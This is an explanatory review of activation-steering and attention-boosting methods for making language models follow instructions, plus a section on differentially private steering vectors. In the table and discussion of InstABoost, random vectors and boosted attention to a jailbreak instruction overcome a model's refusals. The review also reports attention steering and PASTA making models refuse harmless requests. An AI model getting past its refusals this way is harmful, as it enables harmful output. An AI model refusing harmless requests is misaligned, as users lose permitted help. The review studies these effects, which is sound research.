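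The JSON result is disappointing because Stolfo and colleagues introduce the method with a diagram of a steered model writing a performance review rubric as JSON. In three of the four models, steering did not improve JSON compliance at any layer unless the prompt asked for JSON. Converting a vector into words is evidently a poor way to predict whether it will work. The JSON vector's top tokens included "{" and "json", yet it mostly didn't enforce the constraint, whereas Hendel and colleagues had found task vectors that worked without producing any words that described the task.

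This pattern probably arises because the vector acts the same way at every token. That suits lower case or a ban on commas, which apply throughout the answer. JSON needs brackets in particular places, and a title needs angle brackets only at its beginning and end. For titles, the vector sometimes pushed the model so strongly towards brackets that it wrote one opening bracket after another. Quotation marks don't fit this explanation well, since they also belong only at the start and end of the answer, yet steering helped with them in three models.

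Steering toward a language worked much better in some models than in others. When the prompt had no written instruction, Stolfo and colleagues found a layer where steering helped for 17 of 19 languages in Gemma 2 9B but for only 7 in Mistral 7B. Steering toward Bulgarian, Finnish, German, Italian, Portuguese and Russian worked in all four models.

With the instruction in the prompt, the unsteered models already complied 60% to 90% of the time. Steering gave a noticeable gain in two of the four models, but only Phi-3's was statistically significant. Significance was hard to reach because a model that complies with 90% of 163 prompts fails on only about 16, and steering would have to correct at least eight of those without causing any new failures. Small gains in the other models are therefore still possible, but the result gives little reason to expect large ones, and newer models that follow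 instructions better would have even less to gain.

*What Can We Actually Steer?* also found that steering did badly on precise formatting. A broader comparison suggests that formatting is still one of the easier uses for an untrained vector. *On Potentiality and Actuality Of Foundation Models* (2026) compared three kinds of extracted vector (a difference in means, a principal direction and a task vector) with a trained vector on nine behaviours in 18 models. The extracted vectors came close to the trained one only on bullet points, where the best scored 0.88 and the trained vector 0.89. On answering in French, talking like a pirate and writing as a grumpy critic, they did no better than the unsteered model, while the trained vector scored 0.19 to 0.43.

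The failure on French is surprising because steering into other European languages worked in all four earlier models. The steering strength may explain it, since *On Potentiality and Actuality Of Foundation Models* used one of five fixed strengths for each vector, whereas Stolfo and colleagues' rule adjusts the strength for each token.

### Constraints with a detail that varies

IFEval includes a constraint to end the answer with an exact sentence, such as "Is there anything else I can help you with?" The sentence differs from prompt to prompt, and Stolfo and colleagues made one vector from all of them. Write the difference for prompt i as

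dᵢ = s + rᵢ

where s is what all these instructions share, roughly "end with a set phrase", and rᵢ is what is particular to one phrase. The average of the differences is s plus the average of the rᵢ, which is a blend of many phrases and matches none of them. Stolfo and colleagues suggest that this is why the vector failed.

Without a written instruction, the task was impossible, because the prompt didn't contain the required sentence and the vector couldn't. When a written instruction supplies the sentence, the vector only has to strengthen s. The table fits this account. Steering towards a closing sentence helped in none of the four models without the instruction and in three of them with it. The same was true of numbered sections, where the detail that varies is the number of sections.

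When Stolfo and colleagues plotted the individual activation differences dᵢ from Phi-3 in two dimensions, those for the lowercase, JSON and no-comma instructions formed tight, separate clusters, while those for closing sentences were scattered. Braun and colleagues linked the same kind of scatter to unreliable steering.

Specifying a number in an instruction hurts steering less than specifying a sentence. Steering made Phi-3 much better at highlighting parts of its answer, even though those instructions also say how many parts to highlight. They usually set a minimum, which a model that highlights freely will often reach. A model is less likely to produce an exact number of bullet points by chance.

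*Steer Like the LLM* (2026) reran Stolfo and colleagues' code, which Microsoft Research had published in March 2025. It treated the five kinds of format constraint that need a number or a phrase as a separate problem, and also reported results without them. Steering towards one of these constraints would need a separate vector for each number or phrase. Stolfo and colleagues did this for single words, but it is impractical for arbitrary closing sentences.

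### Length

A separate vector for every possible length limit would also be impractical, since users can set limits in words, sentences or lines. Stolfo and colleagues instead made one vector for conciseness by comparing the model's activations on 50 requests with and without added phrases such as "Be concise". They chose the vector's strength by hand, because no single length is correct.

In Phi-3, the vector was added at layer 12. The table shows how this changed the response to a request for a film plot involving a dream, fist fighting and a superpower.

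| Steering strength | Sentences | Words |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 15 | 324 |
| 5 | 9 | 228 |
| 10 | 10 | 203 |
| 20 | 3 | 81 |
| 40 | 1 | 23 |

At strength 40, the whole plot was that a girl dreams of a superpower, fights a rival in the dream and uses her power to save her village. The word count fell with each increase in strength, although the answer at strength 10 had one more sentence than the answer at strength 5. Across 50 requests, answers also became shorter as the strength rose. A vector for verbosity, made from instructions such as "Provide a long answer", made answers longer.

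No formula converts steering strength into a number of sentences, and the same strength shortens some answers more than others. Steering therefore works well for making answers shorter but poorly for setting an exact length, such as three sentences.

Stolfo and colleagues therefore combined the vector with a written length limit. They asked Phi-3 to answer 200 requests in at most one, two, three, four or five sentences, and added the conciseness vector at strength 20 each time. Compliance rose significantly for all five limits.

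Part of this success comes from the limit being a maximum. A two-sentence answer satisfies "at most five sentences", so anything that shortens the output will raise compliance. With a limit of five sentences, the steered answers varied in length and were not all extremely short, but the test can't distinguish a model that keeps to the limit more carefully from one that simply writes less.

A further experiment rules out that explanation by requiring an exact number of sentences. Stolfo and colleagues made a separate vector for each length from one to five sentences, using instructions such as "Answer using 4 sentences", and added the matching vector when the prompt contained the instruction. Compliance improved significantly for one to four sentences but not for five. So vectors can encode something about a particular length, at least for small numbers, but each length needs its own vector.

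### Including and excluding words

For word constraints, Stolfo and colleagues made a separate vector for each word. To make a model use the word "fish", they added requests such as "please include the word fish in your response" to 20 unrelated queries, then subtracted the activations for the plain queries from the activations for the queries with the requests. Because this took only 20 queries, they could make a new vector whenever a user named a new word.

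The strength rule sometimes gave values that were too low here, particularly in Gemma 2 2B. The average z̄ includes prompts on which the model did not follow the instruction, and how strongly an instruction to include a word affects the activations depends on how well the word suits the topic. Stolfo and colleagues therefore used the rule only as a starting point and tried several nearby strengths. For Phi-3, the rule gave about 42 at layer 26 and 52 at layer 28, and they tried values from 40 to 100.

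Steering made both Phi-3 and Gemma 2 2B include the required word more often, with and without the written instruction, but none of these gains was statistically significant. With only 86 prompts, steering would have had to correct at least eight failures, or about nine percentage points, to reach significance, even if it caused no new ones.

Excluding a word turned out to be more interesting. Stolfo and colleagues first built vectors in the obvious way, from instructions such as "ensure the word fish does not appear in the answer". When they converted these vectors into words, the top tokens often included the forbidden word:

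| Word to exclude | Top tokens of the exclusion vector |
|---|---|
| fish | fish, Fish, aqu, marine |
| books | books, Books, book |
| urbanization | urban, Urban, rural |
| adult | youth, Youth, Child, Children |

Adding the "fish" vector would therefore make the model more likely to write about fish. The way the pairs were built probably explains this. The plain query doesn't mention fish at all, so the difference contains two things, the mention of fish and the instruction to avoid it:

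exclusion vector = mention + avoid

The first part seems to be larger for most words. "Adult" was one of the exceptions, and its vector favoured words for young people instead.

The remedy was to build the inclusion vector and subtract it:

inclusion vector = mention + include

−(inclusion vector) = −mention − include

Both parts now push the model away from the word. On held-out prompts, subtracting inclusion vectors gave higher compliance and less repetitive text than adding exclusion vectors. On the test prompts, subtraction significantly reduced the use of forbidden words in both models when the prompt had no written instruction, but only in Gemma 2 2B when it had one.

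In one example, the user asked for the steps to document something in the business software SAP without using the word "step". The unsteered model began its closing remark with "By following these steps", while the steered model wrote "By following this comprehensive guide". Subtraction needed strong steering to work this well. The chosen strengths were −100 for exclusion and 40 for inclusion in Phi-3, and −120 and 80 in Gemma 2 2B.

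Stolfo and colleagues did not compare steering with the simpler technique of blocking a forbidden word's tokens each time the model picks its next token, which guarantees that the word never appears. A similar technique can enforce valid JSON. Steering may produce more natural sentences than blocking a word at the last moment, because it also changes what the model is about to write, but the paper doesn't test this.

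### Two constraints at once

Users often set several constraints at once. Van der Weij and colleagues had found in 2024 that merging vectors for several behaviours into one was largely unsuccessful, so Stolfo and colleagues inserted each constraint's vector separately, at the layer where it had worked best alone.

Steering was tested on Phi-3 with two pairs of constraints: a format constraint plus a length limit, and lower case plus a forbidden word. It improved compliance with every constraint in both pairs, whether or not the prompt stated them. Only the gain for lower case plus a forbidden word, without instructions in the prompt, was marked as significant.

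The constraints in these combinations don't interfere much, which made them easier to combine. Writing in lowercase, for example, has little to do with which words an answer contains. Stolfo and colleagues expected trouble with constraints that conflict. The cosine similarity between two steering directions gives a rough idea of how much. If it is 0.5, a push of 10 along one direction also moves the activation by 5 along the other. The effect is less direct when the pushes are applied at different layers, but the later layers still receive both changes. In the two-dimensional map of Phi-3's activations, "all capitals" and "some words in capitals" lay close together, so a user who steers towards one will probably get some of the other.

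### Vectors from tuned models in base models

A base model follows instructions badly, so its activations may be a poor source of instruction vectors. Stolfo and colleagues tested whether vectors from instruction-tuned models would work better by adding format vectors from the tuned versions of Gemma 2 2B and 9B to the corresponding base models.

Vectors from the tuned models improved compliance in both base models, with and without a written instruction. In Gemma 2 2B, they worked better than the base model's own vectors, which Stolfo and colleagues describe as the first result of this kind. In the 9B model, they helped but did not outperform the base model's own. A conciseness vector from the tuned 9B model also shortened the base model's answers, more so at higher strength. These results agree with Davidson and colleagues' later finding that instruction vectors from tuned models worked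 in several base models.

How much vectors from an instruction-tuned model outperform a base model's own vectors probably depends on how poor the base model's own are. *Small Vectors, Big Effects* (2025) trained steering vectors to improve mathematical reasoning, then moved them between related models. In three groups of models, vectors trained on the instruction-tuned version gave the base model only 28% to 38% of the gain it got from its own vectors. Training had produced a good vector for each base model, which was much harder for a borrowed vector to outperform than the base model's own vectors in Gemma 2 2B.

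Transfer between models of different sizes is harder because their activations have different numbers of entries. *Transferring Linear Features Across Language Models With Model Stitching* (2025) trained a map from one model's activations to another's and used it to move instruction vectors, made with Stolfo and colleagues' method, between the tuned versions of Gemma 2 2B and 9B. For some instructions, steering with the converted vectors worked better than not steering. The converted vectors occasionally matched the receiving model's own vectors but never beat them, and those moved from the small model to the large one were especially weak.

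The paper suggests this may be because the vectors come from the last token of the prompt, a special marker, while the map was trained only on ordinary text. It also gives noise as a possible cause, since some instructions had only about ten pairs of prompts.

### Damage to the answers

Some loss of quality is unavoidable when a model obeys a constraint. For example, a one-sentence answer can't cover everything a good long answer would. A fair test of steering therefore compares its quality loss with the loss from writing the constraint in the prompt.

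By this standard, the average damage was small. For format constraints, steering reduced quality slightly more without a written instruction than with one, but by about as much as adding the instruction to the prompt did. For word inclusion in Phi-3, the average change on a scale from 0 to 1 was −0.03 without the instruction and zero with it. Shortening answers reduced quality more, as expected, whether through steering or a written instruction.

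Output quality falls as steering gets stronger. When Stolfo and colleagues varied the steering strength for forbidden words from 0 to −150, compliance rose and quality fell gradually, so a user can choose how much quality to give up for better compliance.

The averages conceal a few very bad answers. These three are among the ten largest losses in Phi-3:

- Steered towards capitals, the model wrote a story in list form that got stuck. Point after point announced that the villain's redemption was a miracle, then a teaching, then a miracle again. The quality score fell from 1 to 0.4.
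- Asked how the original 13 American colonies differed from Britain's other colonies in North America, the steered model listed Kentucky, Missouri and Mississippi among the 13, while noting that they were not originally British colonies. The score fell from 0.8 to 0.
- A limerick about writing limericks kept its form until the last line, which failed to rhyme. The score fell from 0.8 to 0.2.

Other outputs were strings of nonsensical tokens. These failures were more common in Phi-3 and Mistral 7B than in the Gemma models. Stolfo and colleagues think this may be because Gemma was trained for longer.

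The factual error about the colonies is the most worrying of the three because the perplexity check could not have caught it. The check detects repetition, so a fluent false statement passes. It could also miss repetition, as the story in capitals shows.

IFEval's checks add to the problem. For example, the check for numbered sections confirms that the sections exist but not that they contain anything. Stolfo and colleagues chose layers by compliance score, so they could end up with a layer where steering produces empty sections. A better check on the content would help, but running the GPT-4o evaluation for every candidate layer was too expensive.

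Kang and Kim (2026), in *Enhancing Instruction Following of LLMs via Activation Steering with Dynamic Rejection*, call this kind of damage oversteering, where too much emphasis on the instruction makes the model worse at the task itself. Their method acts on the model's attention instead of adding a vector, and it adjusts the strength at each step by comparing the model's steered predictions with its original ones. Stolfo and colleagues also suggested varying the strength during an answer. Their format rule already does this to some extent, but it always pushes towards the same target, even when the answer has started to go wrong.

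## Strengthening attention to the instruction, and how steering compares with prompting

Adding a steering vector often changes a model's behaviour less than writing the instruction in the prompt does. Some researchers have therefore kept the written instruction and made the model attend to it more strongly. This still steers the model's activations, but without adding a vector.

### Vectors compared with written instructions

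Guardieiro, Khare and colleagues (2025), in *Instruction Following by Principled Boosting Attention of Large Language Models*, compared the two approaches on 15 tasks with Llama 3 8B Instruct. Six tasks called for an emotion such as sadness, four for a persona that seeks power or wealth, two for compliance with harmful requests (jailbreaking), two for correct answers to factual questions and one for harmless continuations of toxic text. The written instructions were short, such as telling the model to answer as if it felt sad. The team chose the vectors' layer and strength on held-out data and rejected settings that made the text too garbled. The table gives the success rates in per cent.

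| | Persona | Emotion | Jailbreak | Factual questions | Toxicity |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No instruction, no steering | 16.0 | 4.3 | 0.6 | 59.0 | 5.0 |
| Written instruction | 86.0 | 69.3 | 0.0 | 62.5 | 64.0 |
| Difference in means | 1.5 | 52.7 | 0.6 | 57.5 | 21.0 |
| Weights of a linear classifier | 58.0 | 27.0 | 66.2 | 59.0 | 48.0 |
| Random vector | 25.5 | 3.3 | 82.5 | 53.5 | 31.0 |

The written instruction did best in every group except jailbreaking, where a random vector beat everything else. A random vector contains no information about harmful requests, so it presumably worked by disrupting the model's refusals. It also "succeeded" on 31% of the toxicity prompts, where a continuation only had to score below a threshold for toxicity. Some of what the other vectors achieved in these two groups may therefore be disruption too. (The paper's scores for the principal direction of paired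 differences, the idea behind in-context vectors, are identical to those for the difference in means in all five groups. That contradicts the paper's own text and is probably a copying error.)

Wu, Arora and colleagues (2025), in *AxBench*, found a large gap on a much wider range of targets. They took 500 concepts, such as the Golden Gate Bridge, and tried to make Gemma 2 2B and 9B work each one into answers to unrelated requests. A language model rated each answer from 0 to 2 on whether it contained the concept, whether it dealt with the request and whether it was fluent. The overall score was the harmonic mean:

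score = 3 / (1/concept + 1/request + 1/fluency)

The overall score is zero if any of the three ratings is zero, so an answer that mentions the bridge in every line but ignores the request scores zero.

Prompting averaged 0.89, compared with 0.62 for fine-tuning with LoRA and 0.24 for the difference in means. The best vector, which Wu and colleagues trained both to detect a concept and to steer towards it, averaged 0.54. Prompting scored 0.71 in the 2B model and 1.07 in the 9B model, while the difference in means scored 0.24 in both.

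The difference in means was poor at steering, although it was among the best methods for detecting whether a text contained a concept. A direction that reliably identifies a concept can therefore still be a poor way to make a model write about it.

However, the training data put it at a disadvantage. GPT-4o mini wrote the examples that contained the concept, while Gemma wrote the ones that didn't, mostly in answer to different requests. The subtraction therefore also captured differences in subject and in the two models' writing styles, which matched pairs would have cancelled. In *Steering LLMs?*, Jørgensen and Hansen (2026) dispute another of the benchmark's results, the poor score of sparse autoencoders. With better selection and labelling of features, sparse autoencoders scored close to LoRA, which itself scored well below prompting.

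Both benchmarks compare vectors and instructions as alternatives, but a user can use them together. Panickssery and colleagues found that combining a vector with a system prompt had a larger effect than the prompt alone, and Stolfo and colleagues found the same for some constraints.

### Multiplying the attention weights

In each attention head, the token that the model is processing gives a weight to itself and to every earlier token. The weights sum to one, and the head's output is an average of the information at those tokens in these proportions. Guardieiro and colleagues' method, InstABoost, changes the weights in three steps:

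1. Mark the tokens in the prompt that belong to the instruction.
2. In every head of every layer, multiply the weights on those tokens by a fixed number M.
3. Divide all the weights by their new total, so that they sum to one again.

Suppose a prompt has four tokens with weights 0.1, 0.1, 0.3 and 0.5, and the first two are the instruction. With M = 4 the weights become 0.4, 0.4, 0.3 and 0.5, which add up to 1.6. Dividing by 1.6 gives 0.25, 0.25, 0.19 and 0.31. The instruction's share of the attention has risen from 20% to 50%. The last two tokens have lost attention, but the ratio between them is still 3 to 5. In general, if ψ is the instruction's share before the change,

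new share = Mψ / (Mψ + 1 − ψ)

(In practice the method adds a constant B to the attention scores before the model converts them into weights. This has the same effect, with M = e^B.)

InstABoost has only one setting, M, which Guardieiro and colleagues chose for each task from values between 1 and 20. It doesn't require contrasting examples or a choice of layer.

They explain the method's effect with a simplified model in which the prompt supplies rules of the form "if these facts hold, add this one". Some rules come from the instruction and others from the rest of the text, and attention decides how much each counts. If m instruction rules and k competing rules apply at some step, boosting multiplies the strength that competing text needs to override the instruction by roughly

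(m·e^B + k) / (m + k)

With two instruction rules, six competing rules and M = 4, this is 14/8, or 1.75. With 98 competing rules, it is 1.06. The protection therefore shrinks as the context grows, including during a long answer, because the model's own output adds to the context. A larger M restores the protection but leaves less attention for the details of the request.

The next table compares InstABoost with the instruction alone and with two other methods that shift attention. PASTA, which Qingru Zhang and colleagues introduced in 2023, reduces attention to everything outside the instruction, but only in heads chosen through a long series of trial runs. SpotLight, from 2025, keeps the instruction's share of attention near a target.

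| | Persona | Emotion | Jailbreak | Factual questions | Toxicity |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Instruction alone | 86.0 | 69.3 | 0.0 | 62.5 | 64.0 |
| With PASTA | 88.5 | 82.3 | 0.0 | 56.0 | 58.0 |
| With SpotLight | 79.0 | 92.7 | 2.5 | 58.0 | 58.0 |
| With InstABoost | 92.5 | 88.0 | 59.4 | 62.5 | 62.0 |

InstABoost clearly helped with emotions, probably helped with personas, and made no real difference to factual questions or toxicity. Its most striking gain was on jailbreaking, where the instruction to begin with "Sure" and answer even if the answer might be harmful never worked until the team boosted attention to it. Attention steering can evidently strengthen harmful instructions too.

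The abstract's claim that InstABoost "matches or outperforms all baselines" is too strong, since SpotLight scored higher on emotions and the random vector did much better on jailbreaks. A safer conclusion is that InstABoost never did noticeably worse than the instruction alone. PASTA and SpotLight scored below the instruction alone in several groups, although each drop is small enough to be noise.

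### Holding attention near a target

*Spotlight Your Instructions* (Venkateswaran and Contractor, 2025) sets a target share of attention for the instruction, ψ_target. Wherever the instruction's share ψ is below the target, SpotLight multiplies the weights on the instruction by ψ_target/ψ and rescales. It changes nothing where the share is already high enough, whereas a fixed multiplier boosts the instruction there too.

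With the same four weights, the instruction's share is 0.2. If the target is 0.4, SpotLight doubles the first two weights, giving 0.2, 0.2, 0.3 and 0.5, which add up to 1.2. After rescaling, the instruction's share is about 0.33. The result always falls short of the target because rescaling also reduces the boosted weights. At the target of 0.1 that Venkateswaran and Contractor used, the shortfall is at most about 0.01.

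They tested seven instruction-tuned models with 3 to 72 billion parameters. On IFEval, the share of prompts on which a model met every constraint rose in all seven, including from 42% to 53% in Qwen2.5 3B, from 45% to 54% in Llama 3.1 70B and from 49% to 55% in Qwen2.5 72B. The average gain over the seven was about eight percentage points, or 18% in relative terms. The paper gives the average as 26%, but that is the relative gain of the model that improved most.

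Even that estimate may be too high for a well-configured model. Without steering, Llama 3.1 8B met every constraint on 42% of prompts in this study, whereas Kang and Kim measured 73.5% for the same model on the same benchmark. Both teams rewrote the prompts to separate the constraints from the request, so the reason for the gap is unclear. In Kang and Kim's tests, SpotLight raised the figure only to 76.3% with a target of 0.1, and lowered it to 59.7% with a target of 0.3.

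SpotLight seems more useful in long conversations. Venkateswaran and Contractor stated the constraints once and then asked five questions. Over the conversation, accuracy fell by an average of 18.2% without steering and 9.3% with it. However, in a related comparison, repeating the constraints in every turn, which requires no access to the model's internals, cut the unsteered models' drop from about 20% to 5%, and combining repetition with steering helped further.

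At higher targets, the model can stop answering the question. Guardieiro and colleagues asked for a definition of art in a sad voice. With a target of 0.4, SpotLight made the model describe its sadness and say nothing about art. With InstABoost, the model still answered the question at M = 19, close to the highest value tested. At high strength, the difference in means made the model repeat phrases about loss and grief. In-context vectors cause a similar loss of fluency, whereas too much attention to the instruction mainly makes the output less relevant.

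SpotLight is more prone to this, probably because its target forces the largest changes on the heads that attend least to the instruction. For example, a head that mostly attends to the previous token might give the instruction 0.1% of its attention. With a target of 0.3, SpotLight multiplies the weights on the instruction by 300 and raises the instruction's share to 23%, which must interfere with whatever the head was doing. InstABoost with M = 4 raises it to only 0.4%.

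Refusals show a similar trade-off. Venkateswaran and Contractor used a system prompt that told models to decline certain topics. Raising the attention target made the models decline more harmful requests, but also more harmless ones with alarming wording, such as how to "kidnap" an audience's attention. PASTA did worse, making two of the models refuse every harmless request.

### Checking each token before accepting it

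To avoid oversteering, Kang and Kim's method, DIRECTER, decides separately for each token how much steering to allow.

Each attention head stores a key and a value for every token already processed. The head compares the current token's query with each key to get a score, converts the scores into weights, and takes the weighted average of the values. DIRECTER multiplies the keys of the instruction's tokens by 100 and leaves the values unchanged.

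The scores are therefore also 100 times larger. A score of 2 becomes 200, which will usually take nearly all of the head's attention. A score of −1 becomes −100, and that token gets almost no attention. This nearly all-or-nothing effect probably explains why Kang and Kim got similar results with any multiplier from 10 to 100,000. To weaken the steering, they apply it to fewer layers.

Before the model starts its answer, DIRECTER ranks the layers. It steers one layer at a time and measures how far this shifts the inputs and outputs of attention throughout the model. It then repeats the following steps for each token:

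1. Compute the model's ordinary prediction. If the second most probable token has less than half the probability of the first, keep this prediction and skip the other steps.
2. Otherwise, steer all the layers and see which token comes out on top.
3. Accept the steered prediction if the ordinary prediction gave that token at least half the probability of its own first choice.
4. If not, drop the half of the layers with the least influence and try again. If no layers are left, use the ordinary prediction.

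Suppose the ordinary prediction gives "steps" a probability of 0.40, "guide" 0.25 and "fish" 0.02. The threshold is half of 0.40, or 0.20, so steering may replace "steps" with "guide" but not with "fish". If "steps" had a probability of 0.70 and "guide" 0.20, nothing else would reach the threshold of 0.35, so the first step would avoid a second computation.

Kang and Kim tested the method on Llama 3.1 8B Instruct, on IFEval, on a benchmark with long documents, and on school mathematics problems that required the answer in JSON. The table shows four of their seven measures and the average of all seven, in per cent. The PASTA and SpotLight results use the settings that worked best on IFEval.

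| | IFEval, every constraint met | Several long documents | Maths, correct format | Maths, correct answer | Average of seven |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No steering | 73.5 | 40.9 | 79.2 | 82.7 | 70.0 |
| Asterisks around the instruction | 75.3 | 44.9 | 83.1 | 82.9 | 71.4 |
| Worked examples in the prompt | 74.8 | 42.2 | 98.9 | 87.1 | 71.2 |
| PASTA | 76.5 | 47.8 | 98.9 | 62.7 | 71.0 |
| SpotLight | 76.3 | 38.8 | 95.4 | 78.7 | 72.1 |
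| DIRECTER | 78.8 | 51.7 | 99.1 | 86.9 | 76.5 |

The mathematics columns show oversteering in PASTA, which got the format almost perfect but lost 20 percentage points on the answers. DIRECTER matched PASTA's format score and improved the answers. Worked examples in the prompt did just as well on this test and needed no access to the model's internals.

About two thirds of DIRECTER's average gain of 6.5 points came from two measures, the JSON format and the long-document tasks with several documents. On IFEval alone, averaging accuracy per prompt and per constraint, it gained 4.3 points in Llama 3.1 8B but less in the other models: 0.3 in Llama 3.2 1B, 3.2 in Qwen2.5 3B, 2.0 in Qwen2.5 7B and 1.9 in Qwen2.5 14B. Worked examples did slightly better than DIRECTER in Qwen2.5 3B, and SpotLight did slightly better in Qwen2.5 7B.

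The check on each token matters more than the steering method. When Kang and Kim kept the number of steered layers fixed, steering a few layers helped slightly, but steering many made accuracy collapse. Adding the same check to PASTA and SpotLight repaired much of the damage at settings that had badly oversteered the model.

Text quality hardly changed with DIRECTER. GPT-4o mini rated its answers 4.40 out of 5, compared with 4.39 without steering, 4.33 for SpotLight and 4.24 for PASTA. It also judged that 91.7% of DIRECTER's answers achieved the main goal of the prompt, up from 84.8% without steering. In one case, the user wanted a song criticising Taylor Swift's "We Are Never Ever Getting Back Together" without the word "together". The unsteered model repeated the title line, while the steered model wrote about never "getting over this". In this example, stronger attention to the prohibition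 didn't make the forbidden word more likely, a problem that occurred with Stolfo and colleagues' exclusion vectors.

DIRECTER generated text about 16% more slowly than the unsteered model and used almost no extra memory. It was more than twice as fast as SpotLight, which has to compute the attention weights twice for every token. DIRECTER changes only stored keys, so unlike methods that edit the attention weights directly, it also works with FlashAttention, a common technique for computing attention faster.

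### What the prompt has to supply

All these methods need an instruction in the prompt, because they can only strengthen what is already there. A steering vector, such as the one for lower case, can work without a written instruction, and it can represent behaviour that is easier to show than to describe.

However, a written instruction can include details that a general steering vector averages away, such as an exact closing sentence, and users can change those details without any advance preparation.

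The methods also require identifying which words are the instruction. Ordinary requests mix the task with the constraints, as in "write an itinerary in Shakespearean style without commas". SpotLight and DIRECTER both used another language model to rewrite the IFEval prompts with the constraints in a separate list. Kang and Kim report that DIRECTER still helped when a simple automatic method located the instruction in mixed prompts.

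Like steering vectors, these methods require access to the model's internals, as *Attention is Case-Sensitive* (2026) points out. A developer can use them, but a customer who uses a model only through a company's interface has to rely on the wording of the prompt.

### Whether models give instructions too little weight

Attention steering adds no new instruction, so its gains suggest that models often process an instruction but give it too little weight. DIRECTER's token check supports this, because even without steering, every token DIRECTER introduced had at least half the probability of the model's first choice. Slightly more emphasis on the instruction was enough to change which token the model chose.

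An instruction is likely to receive a smaller share of the model's attention as the amount of other text grows. Two results are consistent with this. SpotLight halved the loss of accuracy over a conversation, and one of DIRECTER's largest gains was on tasks with several long documents. Repeating the instruction also helped, as we would expect if the problem is diluted attention.

A control experiment by Kang and Kim weakens the case. When they applied DIRECTER to random positions in the prompt instead of the instruction, accuracy on IFEval rose from 77.5% to 79.2%, compared with 81.8% when they steered the instruction itself. About 40% of the gain therefore appeared without deliberately emphasizing the instruction, although some of the random positions must have fallen inside it, and the random result varied by about a point between runs.

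Marking the instruction also gives the model information about which part of the prompt matters. The clearest example is a test in which Venkateswaran and Contractor raised attention to the two facts needed to answer a question, in a prompt with ten paragraphs, most of them irrelevant. The share of exact answers rose by 2 to 6 percentage points, but choosing those facts revealed where the answer was, which an ordinary user wouldn't know. On IFEval, putting asterisks around the instruction gave similar information without changing any attention weights, and produced about a third of DIRECTER's gain in the share of prompts with every constraint met.

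The jailbreaking result is even harder to interpret. The model had been trained to refuse harmful requests, so it was meant to give an instruction to comply little weight. Boosting that instruction raised compliance from zero to 59.4%, but this doesn't establish that the instruction had simply lacked weight, because the random vector overcame refusals more often than boosting did, with no instruction to strengthen.

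Some failures to follow instructions have causes other than too little attention. SpotLight did not improve compliance with constraints such as being helpful or supportive, and InstABoost did not improve performance on factual questions, where the model may just lack the relevant knowledge. Even where more attention does help, it may be compensating for a fault elsewhere, such as in how later layers use the instruction. A direct test would compare a model's attention to the same instruction when the model follows it and when it doesn't.

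Underweighting is a good explanation for some missed constraints, particularly in long prompts, but not for instruction failures in general. It also isn't limited to very small models, since SpotLight improved Qwen2.5 72B, the largest model in any of these tests, by six points. But that model initially met every constraint on only 49% of the prompts, and a model that already meets nearly all constraints has much less room to improve.

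## Adding noise to a steering vector to protect the data behind it

The steering vectors described so far came from public benchmarks and invented examples, which nobody needed to keep secret. A hospital might want to build one from patient histories, so that a model recommends treatments as the hospital's doctors would. Goel and colleagues developed PSA (Private Steering for LLM Alignment) with hospitals and banks in mind. It adds random noise to the vector, which provably limits how much anyone can learn from it about a single record.

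### How an average can leak

A vector averaged over 1,000 records looks safe because each record supplies only a thousandth of it. But suppose the hospital adds one patient and releases an updated vector. Write v for the old average, w for the new one and d for the new patient's activation difference. Then

d = 1001w − 1000v

Anyone who has both vectors can compute d exactly, and d depends on the text of that patient's record. *The Algorithmic Foundations of Differential Privacy* (Dwork and Roth, 2014) describes the same attack on counts. If you know how many people in a medical database have the sickle cell trait, and how many people not named X have it, you can work out whether X has it.

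A single vector can also leak information, because it has thousands of entries. Suppose an attacker has a copy of someone's record and wants to know whether the hospital used it. The attacker runs the record through the same public model, computes its activation difference, and measures how far the hospital's vector extends in that direction. If the hospital used the record, the vector contains a thousandth of that difference, and the other records' contributions mostly cancel.

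As a rough guide, suppose each record's distinctive part is a vector of length 1 pointing in a random direction in 4,096 dimensions. Using the record then raises the measurement by 0.001, and the other 999 records give it a standard deviation of about 0.0005. With a difference of about two standard deviations, someone could tell whether the record was used far more reliably than by guessing, though not with certainty.

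Something similar happened in genetics. Studies of a disease used to publish only how common each DNA variant was among the patients, because researchers assumed that averages were anonymous. Dwork and Roth explain that anyone who had a person's DNA could in theory use these averages to tell whether that person was among the patients, and therefore had the disease. The US National Institutes of Health and the Wellcome Trust ended public access to such data from the studies they fund.

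An outsider who sees only a steered model's answers has less to work with than one who has the vector. PSA's guarantee covers both.

### What differential privacy promises

Differential privacy compares what an algorithm does with two datasets, D and D′, that differ in one record. A randomised algorithm A is (ε, δ)-differentially private if, for every such pair and every set Q of possible results,

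Pr[A(D) ∈ Q] ≤ e^ε × Pr[A(D′) ∈ Q] + δ

For PSA, A is the procedure that makes the vector. Q could be the set of vectors that would convince an attacker that the hospital used a certain patient's record. Suppose such a vector comes up 10% of the time without the record. With ε = 0.5 and a negligible δ, it can come up at most 16.5% of the time with the record, because e^0.5 is about 1.65. The privacy budget ε therefore limits how strong the evidence about any one record can be. δ is a small amount by which the probability with the record can exceed e^ε times the probability without it.

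Dwork and Roth illustrate the idea with an old survey technique for embarrassing questions. Each person flips a coin in private. On tails they answer truthfully, and on heads they flip again and say "yes" for heads and "no" for tails. Someone whose true answer is "yes" says "yes" three quarters of the time, and someone whose true answer is "no" says "yes" a quarter of the time. The ratio of these probabilities is 3, so ε is ln 3, or about 1.1, and δ is zero. A single response doesn't prove what that person's true answer is, but if a fraction p of the population would truthfully say "yes", the expected share of "yes" responses is 1/4 + p/2, so the researcher can still estimate p.

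The randomness is essential. If an algorithm always gave the same result for the same data, replacing some record would change that result, and anyone who knew the other records could tell which version of that record the algorithm had used.

Differential privacy doesn't prevent people from learning facts about a group. A study may show that smoking causes cancer, and an insurer may then charge a known smoker more. The smoker is worse off, but would have been just as badly off without taking part in the study. Similarly, a steered model may reveal that a hospital usually treats a condition with a certain drug, which tells users something about every patient with that condition. Differential privacy guarantees that the model would have revealed almost the same thing if any one patient's record had been different.

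### Sensitivity and Gaussian noise

The amount of noise an algorithm needs depends on its sensitivity, Δ, which is the furthest that replacing one record can move its result. For an average of n vectors, each of length at most 1, the largest change comes from replacing a vector of length 1 with its opposite. This moves the sum by 2 and the average by 2/n, so Δ = 2/n.

The Gaussian mechanism hides this change by adding an independent random number to every entry of the result. The numbers come from a normal distribution with mean zero and standard deviation

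σ = Δ√(2 ln(1.25/δ)) / ε

A smaller ε needs more noise, and a larger dataset needs less, because Δ shrinks as n grows.

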